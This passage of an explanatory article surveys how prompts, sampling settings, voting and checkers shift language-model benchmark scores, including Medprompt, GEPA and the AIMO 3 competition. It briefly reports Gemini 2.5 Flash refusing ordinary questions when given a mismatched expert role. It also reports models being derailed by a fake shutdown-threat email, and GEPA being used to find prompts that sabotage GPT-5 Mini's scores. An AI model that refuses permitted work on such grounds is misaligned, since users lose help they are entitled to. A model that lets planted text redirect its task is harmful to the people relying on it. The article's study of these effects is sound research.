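| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 answered the plain question in about two tokens, while GPT-4o wrote about 300 without being asked, and the step-by-step prompt no longer changed its score. In the same table, Llama 3.1 405B with the taught strategy almost exactly matched an unprompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released about a year later. When both models used the strategy, the gap between them fell from 25 points to under 2. But these are toy puzzles, and Gemini had almost no room to improve.

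Many current models have a switch that turns on a reasoning mode, which is the nearest equivalent of "think step by step". *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial questions, tested six models with the switch on and off. Turning it on added about 3.5 points on average, at about 2.5 times the cost. The effect ranged from a 2-point loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a 13-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 85% to 98%.

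### The rise and fall of Medprompt

The best-known case of prompting beating specialised training comes from medicine. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model with extra medical training, held the record of 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a method called Medprompt to test whether a general model could beat that score with prompting alone.

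The method begins with a set of practice questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes its own reasoning for each, and the software keeps only the reasoning that led to a right answer. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes its final answer. The order changes because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

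Medprompt, which combines prompting methods with voting, raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 81.7% with a plain prompt to 90.2%, with 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. Five random examples raised the score to 83.9%. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the examples made the largest single difference, raising it to 87.3%. Choosing examples similar to the question raised it to 88.4%. Shuffling the answer choices and voting added the last 1.8 points, so the gain didn't come from prompting alone.

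A year later, some of the same group tried the method on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024). With a short, plain prompt, the model scored about 96% on MedQA. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy. Voting still helped somewhat, but it took a lot of compute.

Medprompt closed about 60% of the gap between plain GPT-4 and plain o1-preview. Unlike the gains from voting in the Minerva experiments, much of this gain remains when the stronger model can use the method too, because the examples did not help o1-preview. A prompt can narrow a gap permanently when it gets an older model to do something the newer one does by default. GPT-4 with Medprompt still scored about 6 points below o1-preview and made well over twice as many errors.

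### Politeness, threats and expert roles

Many prompting tips are ways to ask for better work without adding any information about the task. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They put the GPQA Diamond questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times under each of four prompts, many more repetitions than is usual. Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed the success rate on one question by 61 points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole benchmark, the change in wording made no significant difference for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the polite wording on one of the three measures.

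Threats and bribes did no better. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested five models 25 times on each question under a baseline prompt and eight variations, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. On GPQA Diamond, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were significant, and the effects were small. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by nearly 10 points on a set of engineering questions, but didn't help the other models in the same way. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the model replied to the email instead of answering the question.

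The big AI companies recommend telling the model that it is an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models in *Playing Pretend* and found no expert role that reliably improved any of them on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 9 points from expert roles on another benchmark, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. When given the wrong speciality, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 10 of every 25 attempts, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. A later study, summarised by Search Engine Journal, found that expert roles improved tone and safety but reduced factual accuracy, most of all in the models that follow instructions best.

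Asking a model to check its own answer is also unreliable. On the materials-science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction prompts made answers longer but didn't consistently improve accuracy, and some models did worse.

Results on single questions swing with the prompt's wording, so choosing the best wording for each question would raise the total score a lot. But the Wharton group found no way to predict which wording suits which question. Choosing among prompts therefore poses the same selection problem as choosing among samples.

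None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, but the trend from 2023 to 2025 gives little reason to expect threats or flattery to work better on them.

### Format and missing information

A prompt that gives the model a fact it needs, such as the required answer format, can raise scores greatly without changing how well the model reasons.

Pushkin and colleagues give a drastic example of how grading can change a score. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash marks and the answer, and a simple grading program looks for that pattern. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 3.0% under this program, because it rarely copied the pattern. It scored 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for just the final number. Mathstral scored 60.8% under the same program and 72.2% with the follow-up, so its 58-point lead over Qwen became a 15-point deficit. Anyone who measures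 a capability gap first has to rule out that the grading method caused it.

Format instructions can also make a model more consistent without making it more capable. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction on how to phrase the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points. The share it got right in most runs barely changed, so the instruction added almost nothing for someone who already takes a majority vote.

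Information about the task itself can be worth far more. The best recent evidence comes from software that writes the prompts.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that improves prompts by trial and error. It needs a set of practice tasks, a way to score them, and preferably feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats the following steps.

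1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on a few practice tasks.
2. Give a language model the prompt, the full record of what happened, the scores and the feedback, and ask it to rewrite the instructions.
3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. The search tends to get stuck if step 1 always picks the current best prompt, so GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task, except those that another prompt makes redundant. It then picks among them at random, favouring those that are best on more tasks. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this raised the average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when always picking the current best prompt.

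The finished prompts give the kind of practical advice an experienced colleague might offer. In one task, HotpotQA, the answers are spread over several documents, and the software searches twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version says that the first search usually finds only part of the relevant information and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

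Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They mainly compared GEPA with other ways of improving the same model, but their results also allow a comparison between the two models. A negative gap means Qwen was ahead.

| Task | Qwen3 8B: plain, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: plain, GEPA | Gap, both plain | Gap, both GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3, 62.3 | 38.0, 69.0 | −4.3 | 6.7 |
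| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3, 52.3 | 46.3, 51.7 | 11.0 | −0.7 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8, 91.9 | 78.6, 94.5 | −2.3 | 2.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9, 38.6 | 47.8, 52.7 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3, 32.0 | 49.3, 59.3 | 22.0 | 27.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7, 52.0 | 58.2, 64.1 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Average | 45.2, 54.9 | 53.0, 65.2 | 7.8 | 10.4 |

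On average, the weaker model with an optimised prompt beats the stronger model with a plain prompt by about 2 points. That closes 123% of the gap, but the comparison favours the weaker model because only its prompt is optimised. When GEPA optimises the prompts for both models, the gap grows from 7.8 points to 10.4. HoVer is the only task on which it narrows.

The gains also depend on the kind of task. Qwen improved by 11 to 20 points on the three tasks that involve searching documents or handling private data, where the starting prompt left out much of how to do them well. It improved by 2 to 5 points on instruction-following and mathematics. On AIME 2025, optimised Qwen was still 17 points behind unoptimised GPT-4.1 Mini.

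Another experiment suggests that GEPA's prompts mostly capture information about the task rather than the model. Prompts developed entirely with Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, three quarters of the gain from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Someone with the stronger model can therefore copy the weaker model's prompt.

GEPA raised Qwen's average score by 9.6 points, while reinforcement learning with 24,000 practice attempts per task raised it by 3.7. GEPA also used far fewer attempts. Reinforcement learning did better only on AIME, where it reached 38% and GEPA reached 32%. However, the starting prompts were very bare. A careful engineer would probably have started with better ones, leaving less for GEPA to add.

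The effect can be even larger when the model lacks specialised knowledge. GPT-4o wrote programs for a new AMD chip, with up to ten attempts per program and error messages between attempts. On average, its programs used 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. Giving it pages from the technical manuals raised this to 16%. A single prompt from GEPA, containing lessons from earlier failures and the manuals, raised it to 27% without any manual pages.

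Prompts can lower performance just as effectively. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, it added trivia about honey and dolphins to an otherwise normal instruction. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the words "final answer" instead of the number.

### Temperature

A sampling setting adds no information, so there is less to gain from it. For next-token scores z₁, z₂, … and temperature T, the probability of token i is

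pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The formula acts on one token at a time, whereas power sampling, a newer method, favours whole answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect of temperature on coverage more thoroughly than anyone before them. They tested four small open models on programming problems, MATH-500, and puzzles about what characters think other characters believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

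Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding gave the right answer, the success rate started at 100% at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose. If it gave a wrong answer, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. The temperature of the peak varied by question, which suggests spreading the samples over several temperatures.

Orly and colleagues worked out the best possible mix for each number of samples. For any given fixed temperature, the mix did about 10% better at some sample counts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples.

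One temperature is usually enough. Suppose two questions have different ideal temperatures, and each sample succeeds 2% of the time at its question's ideal temperature and never at the other's. Splitting 100 samples equally between the two temperatures gives a 64% chance of solving each question. If a temperature in between succeeds 1.5% of the time on both questions, using it for all 100 samples raises that chance to 78%. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than half the ideal rate, here below 1%. For most questions of similar difficulty, a compromise temperature keeps more than half of the ideal rate.

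With 100 samples per question, temperature matters much only for questions that the model solves about 1% of the time, so a user can tune for those and ignore the rest. At any sensible temperature, the model will almost certainly find at least one correct answer to a question that it solves one time in five, and will almost certainly find none for a question that it solves one time in a million.

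All this concerns coverage, but when only one answer is returned, a low temperature is often good enough. In *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged news statements as true, false or unclear, and one answer at low temperature was as reliable as a majority vote. The prompt allowed only a verdict, without an explanation, so there was little variation for a vote to average out.

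### The dispute over min-p

High temperatures produce variety, but they also let in tokens that make no sense. Min-p sampling removes the least likely tokens before each draw, keeping only those whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction set to 0.1, the cutoff is 6% when the top token has a probability of 60%, and 1% when it has a probability of 10%. The filter is strict when one token is much more likely than the rest and loose when many are plausible.

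Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024). They reported better results than older filters on GPQA, GSM8K and creative writing, especially at high temperatures, and human readers seemed to prefer its output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They found that the human study had omitted about a third of its data and misused statistical tests, and that the full data didn't show min-p to be better. When they gave every method the same amount of tuning on GSM8K, min-p's advantage largely vanished.

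The critique is persuasive about the benchmarks, because trying more settings for a method tends to raise its best score by luck. Min-p may still be useful to someone who wants a high temperature for other reasons, such as generating varied fiction, but it does little to help a weaker model catch up.

### Why variety helps best-of-N more than voting

Varied prompts can raise coverage more than temperature alone. Wang and colleagues had language models suggest ideas for solving each problem, then put a different idea in the prompt for each sample. With 100 samples from GPT-4o-mini, ideas from four models raised coverage from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 73% to 79% on MATH. Adding irrelevant text, such as baking tips, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word.

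An example with two questions shows why using more than one prompt helps when a perfect verifier picks the answer and can hurt when a vote does. Suppose prompt A gets question 1 right in 20% of samples and never gets question 2 right, while prompt B does the reverse. A hundred samples per question with prompt A alone will almost certainly include a right answer to question 1, but none to question 2. Fifty samples per question with each prompt will almost certainly include a right answer to both, so coverage rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

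Now suppose that each question also has a popular wrong answer, which appears in 15% of samples under either prompt, and that the other mistakes are scattered. A vote over many samples with prompt A gets question 1 right, by 20% to 15%. With the prompts mixed, the right answer to each question drops to 10% of samples, so the vote gets both questions wrong. Mixing prompts, which entrants in the AIMO 3 mathematics competition also tried, helps a vote only if it reduces the popular wrong answer's share more than the right answer's.

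## What did the AIMO 3 mathematics competition show about prompts and model size?

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a series of prize competitions in which teams write programs that solve hard mathematics problems within a fixed amount of computing. The third round, AIMO 3, took place in 2026 and drew more than 4,000 teams, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). In *Model Capability Dominates*, one entrant, Nitarach (2026), tested whether a mix of prompts improves the result of a vote by giving different problem-solving strategies to the attempts that voted on each answer. Nitarach also tried other models.

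Mixing the prompts made no measurable difference, while switching to a smaller model lowered the score by about eight points out of 50. This result is sound, but several of the arguments around it are flawed, including one based on a set of correlations that would have been the same whatever the model did.

### The set-up

The problems range up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99,999. Each program had five hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip to answer 50 problems, which it received one at a time. Nitarach used GPT-OSS-120B, the larger counterpart of GPT-OSS-20B, with no extra training. For each problem, the program followed these steps.

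1. Divide the remaining time equally among the remaining problems. At the start, this gives about 340 seconds per problem.
2. Start eight attempts at once, all with the same prompt and a temperature of 1, but with different random seeds.
3. Let each attempt write Python code, run it and carry on from the result.
4. If four attempts agree on an answer greater than 1, cancel the others.
5. Pick the final answer by a weighted vote.

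The weights favour confident attempts, meaning those with low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low when a few tokens get most of the probability. Each attempt's vote has a weight of 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1). An attempt with an entropy of 0.1 gets a weight of 6 and one with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.9, so one attempt at the lower entropy can outvote three at the higher.

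Nitarach ran this baseline 21 times. It averaged 39.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

### What the prompts changed

The argument for mixing prompts came from the formula for effective sample size. Under that formula, eight attempts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. Attempts that follow different strategies might make different mistakes, which would raise that number.

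Nitarach wrote four prompts. The original tells the model to understand the problem, explore several approaches, plan, carry out the plan and verify the answer. "Small cases first" tells it to compute the answer for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, spot a pattern and prove it. "Work backwards" tells it to list the constraints on the answer and rule out values that violate them. "Classify" tells it to name the branch of mathematics and recall the standard techniques. Two more prompts tell the model to start by writing code, or to write out equations before any code.

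| Change to the baseline | Score out of 50 | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 21 |
| Mix: 5 original, 1 of each other strategy | 40 | 1 |
| Mix: 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 | 1 |
| Mix: 2 of each | 38 | 1 |
| All 8 small cases first | 37 | 1 |
| All 8 work backwards | 39 | 1 |
| All 8 classify | 36 | 1 |
| All 8 code first | 37.7 (41, 38, 34) | 3 |
| Equations before code | 39 | 1 |
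| Temperature 0.5 | 38 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 | 1 |
| Temperature 1.2, with a slightly stricter min-p filter | 37 | 1 |
| Mix of 2 of each, at temperature 0.5 | 36 | 1 |

Two of the three mixes in the table scored above the baseline's average, and the three together average 39.3, the same as the baseline. These results don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance.

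Most of these differences are noise. When the same program varies by 1.7 points from run to run, one run of a new variant has to score about 3.5 points above or below the baseline's average before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the variants that ran only once differed by that much. A single run can easily mislead. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but then scored 38 and 34.

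Nitarach gives special weight to the mix at temperature 0.5, because a low temperature leaves less random variety and should give mixed prompts the best chance to help. The mix scored 36 there, and the original prompt alone scored 38. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this "critical test" doesn't show which is better.

The flat scores are still useful because they limit how large the effect could be. If the three mixes at temperature 1 have the same true average, their pooled result rules out an effect much bigger than two points in either direction.

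This limit is unsurprising, though, given what the prompts contained. None of them gave the model a fact about the task that it lacked, and the big gains from prompting usually come from supplying such facts. The original prompt already included advice to look for patterns, test simple cases and try working backwards when stuck, and the alternatives mostly removed advice.

Nitarach's records of the baseline don't quite agree. An appendix gives thirteen baseline scores, but the log of submissions up to 29 March has only ten. The three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38, the same as the scores of the three prompt mixes, so those runs may have been counted as baseline runs by mistake. The log also contains a baseline run of 44, marked as lucky, although the 21 runs supposedly range from 34 to 42. Neither discrepancy matters much for the average, which is 39.8 across the ten logged runs.

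### Nineteen correlations that had to be negative

Nitarach argues that the scores stayed flat because a high temperature already makes the attempts' errors independent, leaving no correlation for varied prompts to remove. The evidence is a table of nineteen correlations between attempts at the same problem, all of them negative.

Suppose v of the N attempts at a problem are correct, so that the observed success rate is p̂ = v/N. Nitarach estimates the correlation as

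ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are correct. The second is the share one would expect if the attempts were independent. This looks reasonable until p̂ is replaced by v/N, after which the numerator becomes

(v/N) × [(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N] = −(v/N) × (N − v) / (N(N − 1)) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

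ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1)

The number of correct attempts has cancelled out. The result depends only on how many attempts there were, and it is always negative.

The published values match. Eleven problems with three attempts each all gave −0.500, or −1/2. One with five attempts gave −0.250, or −1/4. Those with eight gave −0.143, or −1/7, and those with sixteen gave −0.067, or −1/15. Nitarach noticed that −0.500 was the lowest value possible with three attempts and treated those results as confirming only the sign, but the sign was also fixed in advance.

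The same thing happens with a small pack of cards. If five of eight cards are red and someone removes a red one, four of the remaining seven are red, which is 57% rather than 62.5%, so drawing a red card seems to make the next one less likely to be red. Eight coin tosses would produce the same "correlation", and so would eight attempts copied from each other, as long as they weren't all right or all wrong. The formula doesn't work for problems where every attempt agreed, so Nitarach left them out, even though strong dependence would show up in exactly those problems.

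The nineteen numbers therefore don't show whether errors were correlated. The attempts on any given problem were probably close to independent, like the separate runs that Bay and Yearick compared. Even if they were, a new prompt could still have helped the vote by making the model favour the right answer over a popular wrong one. But the scores didn't move, which is a reason to doubt that these prompts did so.

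### Eight points between two models

The model comparison used the same competition and mostly the same program. GPT-OSS models are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. The "active" parameters are those used for a given token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 8 | 39.3 (21 runs) |
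| GPT-OSS-120B, longer prompt | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 3 | 28.3 (26, 28, 31) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 8 | 31.0 (35, 28, 30) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 120 billion | 12 billion | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 16 | 23 |

With eight attempts each, the two GPT-OSS models are 8.3 points apart. The small model's three runs vary a lot, so its average has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gap is about four standard errors, which is far stronger evidence than any result in the prompt table.

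Three runs are too few to estimate well how much the small model's scores vary, but a cruder check supports the same conclusion. Two of the small model's runs scored below all 21 of the large model's. If the models were equally good, the small model would get both of the two lowest scores out of 24 only about 1% of the time.

Nitarach says the gap is four times as large as any prompt effect, counting prompt effects as two points either way. But the classify prompt lost 3.3 points, which would make the ratio about two and a half, and the results are too noisy to establish the true ratio. The first version of the paper reported a gap of 17 points and claimed that capability dominated "by an order of magnitude". That gap was apparently the distance to the models that scored 23, which ran with different numbers of attempts, so the revised comparison is much fairer.

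The large GPT-OSS model does only about 40% more arithmetic per token than the small one, because it has 5.1 billion active parameters against 3.6 billion. With equal compute, the small model could make about eleven attempts instead of eight. Going from three attempts to eight raised its average by 2.7 points, which is within the noise, so three more attempts would be very unlikely to close the eight-point gap. The large model's main drawback is memory use, since its weights fill about 75 of the chip's 80 gigabytes.

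The gap also stayed about the same as the number of votes rose. With three attempts each, the models were 7.7 points apart, although the large model ran only once in that setting and with a different prompt. Giving only the small model the extra five attempts closes about a third of that gap, leaving it five points behind.

Parameter count is still not a good guide to capability. Nemotron-Super-120B has slightly more parameters than GPT-OSS-120B and more than twice as many active ones, yet with three attempts it scored 13 points lower. It does well on other competition problems, scoring about 95% on a set from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. It may have been badly matched to the program, or slow, because more active parameters mean fewer tokens in the same time. Following Nitarach's advice to use the largest model that fits would have meant choosing the lower-scoring model.

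Štefánik and colleagues state in a footnote that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, ranked in the competition's top three. If so, a small model did far better than Nitarach's results would suggest. But the footnote gives no score, and the ranking is hard to reconcile with the larger GPT-OSS-20B's score of 31.

### Why did thirty-two attempts do worse than eight?

GPT-OSS-20B scored 31.0 with eight attempts and 26 with thirty-two. All the attempts at a problem had to share one chip for about 340 seconds, so each attempt had much less time when there were thirty-two. Nitarach takes the lower score as proof that more attempts can hurt performance. They can, but this experiment compares many short attempts with a few longer ones, so it doesn't show how the model would score with thirty-two full-length attempts.

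It was also a single run, so the drop could be partly bad luck. The small model's scores varied by several points between identical runs, and one of its three-attempt runs also scored 26.

Nitarach explains it by saying that the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%. Those percentages look like measurements, but an appendix shows how Nitarach got the equivalent figure of 69% for the large model. It comes from working backwards from the score, using

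expected score = 50 × (chance that at least 5 of 8 attempts are correct)

The same method, adjusted for the number of attempts, reproduces the 61% and the 52%. The fall in accuracy therefore only restates the fall in score and can't explain it.

The formula also assumes that all 50 problems are equally hard and that a correct answer needs more than half the votes. If the problems were equally hard, the large model's score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.9, but the actual standard deviation was 1.7. The model probably solves most of the problems nearly every time and fails a few nearly every time, so that chance affects only the dozen or so in between.

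### How much did the vote throw away?

The competition's hosts measured coverage separately. According to Nitarach, they found that GPT-OSS-120B had a pass@20 of about 45.5 out of 50 (95% confidence interval 43 to 48). Nitarach calls the difference between this and the voting score "selection loss" and mistakenly puts it at six points from the best run of 42, when that difference is 3.5 points. The difference from the average of 39.3 is 6.2 points, and the average is the fairer starting point because the best of 21 runs partly reflects luck.

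The two numbers also come from different problems. *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026), a talk by another entrant, lists 50 public problems and a separate 50 private ones. The scores teams see during the competition come from the public set. Nitarach's scores date from before submissions closed, so they must be from that set, while the hosts' 45.5 is from the private set. If one set was harder, the difference between the two numbers partly reflects the difficulty of the problems.

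Another part of the six points comes from the hosts' larger number of attempts, not from selection. Nitarach describes the loss as cases where the right answer is among the eight attempts but gets outvoted. The hosts took twenty attempts, and some of their right answers would not have appeared in eight. Measuring selection loss properly would require checking how often the right answer was in the same eight attempts that the vote used.

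With a hundred attempts per problem, coverage rose to about 49 out of 50, and the hosts found only one problem across both sets that the model never solved. Random guessing can't explain this, since a hundred guesses at a number below 100,000 would include the answer about 0.1% of the time. A model that anyone could download could therefore solve almost every problem in the competition, given enough attempts.

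That doesn't mean the model is almost good enough to score 49. If it solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a hundred attempts will include a right answer 87% of the time, twenty will 33% of the time, and eight only 15%. The problems that separate 45.5 from 49 are probably about this hard for the model. Even when a right answer appears, a vote will usually miss it. Scoring 49 would take more than twelve times as many attempts as the baseline used, and a way to recognise the right answer.

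Recognising a correct answer is hard on these problems. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) contrasts them with factorising a large number, where anyone can check an answer by multiplying. The answer to an olympiad problem is an integer, and confirming it can take as much mathematics as finding it. A model can also reach the right integer by spotting a pattern in small cases, without working out why the pattern holds.

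### What it took to win

Nitarach gives 46 as the top score on the leaderboard in April 2026. Nakago pointed out in July that nobody had reached 47, the score required for the competition's overall prize. Nakago also says that an open model had reached 47 on pass@20, citing the same post by the hosts that Nitarach cites. That score of 47 is slightly above Nitarach's 45.5 but within its confidence interval.

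The most common method was to run several attempts in parallel and choose the answer by a majority or entropy-weighted vote. Some teams had the model read several earlier solutions and write an improved one, over repeated rounds. Another entrant let the attempts share the results of their code while they were still running. Nakago and Yoshihara's team, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained GPT-OSS-120B further on solutions written by stronger open models. Nakago found that existing mathematics data easily improved models of around 20 billion parameters, but that improving one of over 100 billion was very difficult.

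Luck played a large part in who won. According to Nakago, the final results reshuffled the leaderboard, and a high-variance approach won. A program that uses its time aggressively scores lower on average but occasionally does very well, which suited a contest where only the top few places won prize money. Nakago estimated that if 200 teams submitted such a program, about four would reach 45, while a steadier program with a better average would have almost no chance of reaching it.

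Even Nitarach's baseline could have produced a 46 if enough people had tried it. Nitarach estimates that each run had a 5.6% chance of reaching 42 and recommends resubmitting it unchanged in the hope of a lucky score. If 4,000 teams had each submitted it forty times, and its scores followed a normal curve, about six of those 160,000 runs would have scored 46 or more. Most teams didn't do this, and a normal curve is a crude guide so far from the average. Still, the top score is weak evidence that the top program was better, and 21 runs of one ordinary program are more useful for comparing methods.

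The earlier competitions are the strongest evidence that the model matters more than the method. Team Numina won AIMO 1 in 2024, beating more than a thousand other teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Nitarach reports that it scored 29 out of 50, using a majority vote over 48 candidate solutions per problem. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company's team won AIMO 2 in 2025, scoring 34 out of 50 in five hours on four of its own L4 chips. That team had trained its own model on 540,000 problems. It generated up to 64 candidate solutions per problem and used a trained selector that compared them with each other.

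A year later, one entrant with a downloaded model, no training and eight attempts averaged 39.3, although Yoshihara says the problems had become harder. Some of the improvement came from the hardware, since an H100 is far more powerful than an L4, and some from letting the model run code, though that wasn't new in 2026. But the number of votes had fallen by a factor of eight since AIMO 2, so extra sampling can't explain the improvement.

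Commercial models had passed this point earlier. Nitarach cites a 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and the AIMO organisers in which commercial models, given enough compute, solved all 50 AIMO 2 problems, 16 more than the winning team. Those models had far more time and hardware than Kaggle, which hosts the competition, allowed its entrants, so the 16-point gap reflects both better models and a larger inference budget.

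## When does a checker let a weaker model catch up?

The vote in AIMO 3 discarded right answers that the model had already found. A perfect verifier, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, would have kept them. With such a verifier, a user can sample until an answer passes, so accuracy rises to coverage.

A perfect verifier shrinks the gap even when both models use it, because with enough samples both approach 100% accuracy on every problem they can solve at all. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, which reduces the weaker model's accuracy more than the stronger model's.

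### Where perfect checkers exist

Some answers, such as Hadamard matrices, are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can quickly confirm that a grid has this property, but for some sizes nobody knew an example for decades. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that three researchers working with Claude announced examples for all twelve missing sizes below 2,000. Any failed attempts along the way would not affect the result, because the final matrices can be checked.

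Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq do the same job for mathematics written in a formal language. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that used 1.6 million lines of Rocq to verify a small operating system. Most of those lines are proofs that nobody needs to read if Rocq accepts them, but a person still has to make sure that they prove the right theorem.

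A proof can also compile while relying on an axiom it shouldn't use. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, guarded against this with a tool that compares the theorem with the original statement and restricts the axioms. They tested four models on 50 university competition problems stated in Lean. With an ordinary coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 46 and Kimi K3, an open model, proved 4. With a workflow that added a reviewer, a library of earlier lemmas and the checking tool, GPT-5.6 Sol proved all 50 and Kimi K3 proved 47.

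That is about as close as a weaker model gets to catching up, but the results are provisional and the workflow added much more than a checker. The same workflow raised GLM-5.3's score from 2 problems to 25 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 4 to 13. Even a perfect checker can't help if the model never writes a correct proof.

Unit tests are a perfect verifier only if they cover every case that matters, which they rarely do. An agent test that reports whether each submission was correct also provides a perfect verifier, but most real tasks don't have one.

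### The limit set by an imperfect checker

Suppose right answers always pass and wrong answers pass at rate f. A sample is right with probability p, and it is wrong but passes with probability (1 − p)f. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is therefore

accuracy of accepted answers = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but a sample that passes is no more likely to be right.

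Suppose a checker passes 5% of wrong answers. With enough samples, a weak model with p = 10% reaches 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%. It needs about 14 samples to beat a single try from a strong model with p = 60%. But the strong model reaches 97% with the same checker. The gap falls from 50 points to 28, and the weak model still returns nearly ten times as many wrong answers.

The checker leaves the gap in odds unchanged, because it multiplies any model's odds of being right by 1/f, which is 20 here. The weak model's odds rise from 1/9 to about 2.2 and the strong model's from 1.5 to 30, so the strong model's odds remain 13.5 times the weak model's. To match the strong model's 97%, the weak model would need its own better checker, one that passes only one wrong answer in 270.

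False rejections can also lower the weak model's limit. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that if a checker never passes a wrong answer, false rejections only slow the search. In general, checking multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. If the checker in the example also rejected half of all right answers, the weak model's limit would fall from 69% to 53%.

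Voting can get around the limit when answers are short. The formula assumes the user returns the first answer that passes. If the problem asks for a number, the user can instead collect many accepted answers and take a vote, which the right answer would win easily with 69% of them. Programs and proofs are hardly ever identical, so a simple vote doesn't work for them.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

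In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws", Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of what this limit means for weaker models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker, then used extended versions with many more tests to see which of the accepted programs worked. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

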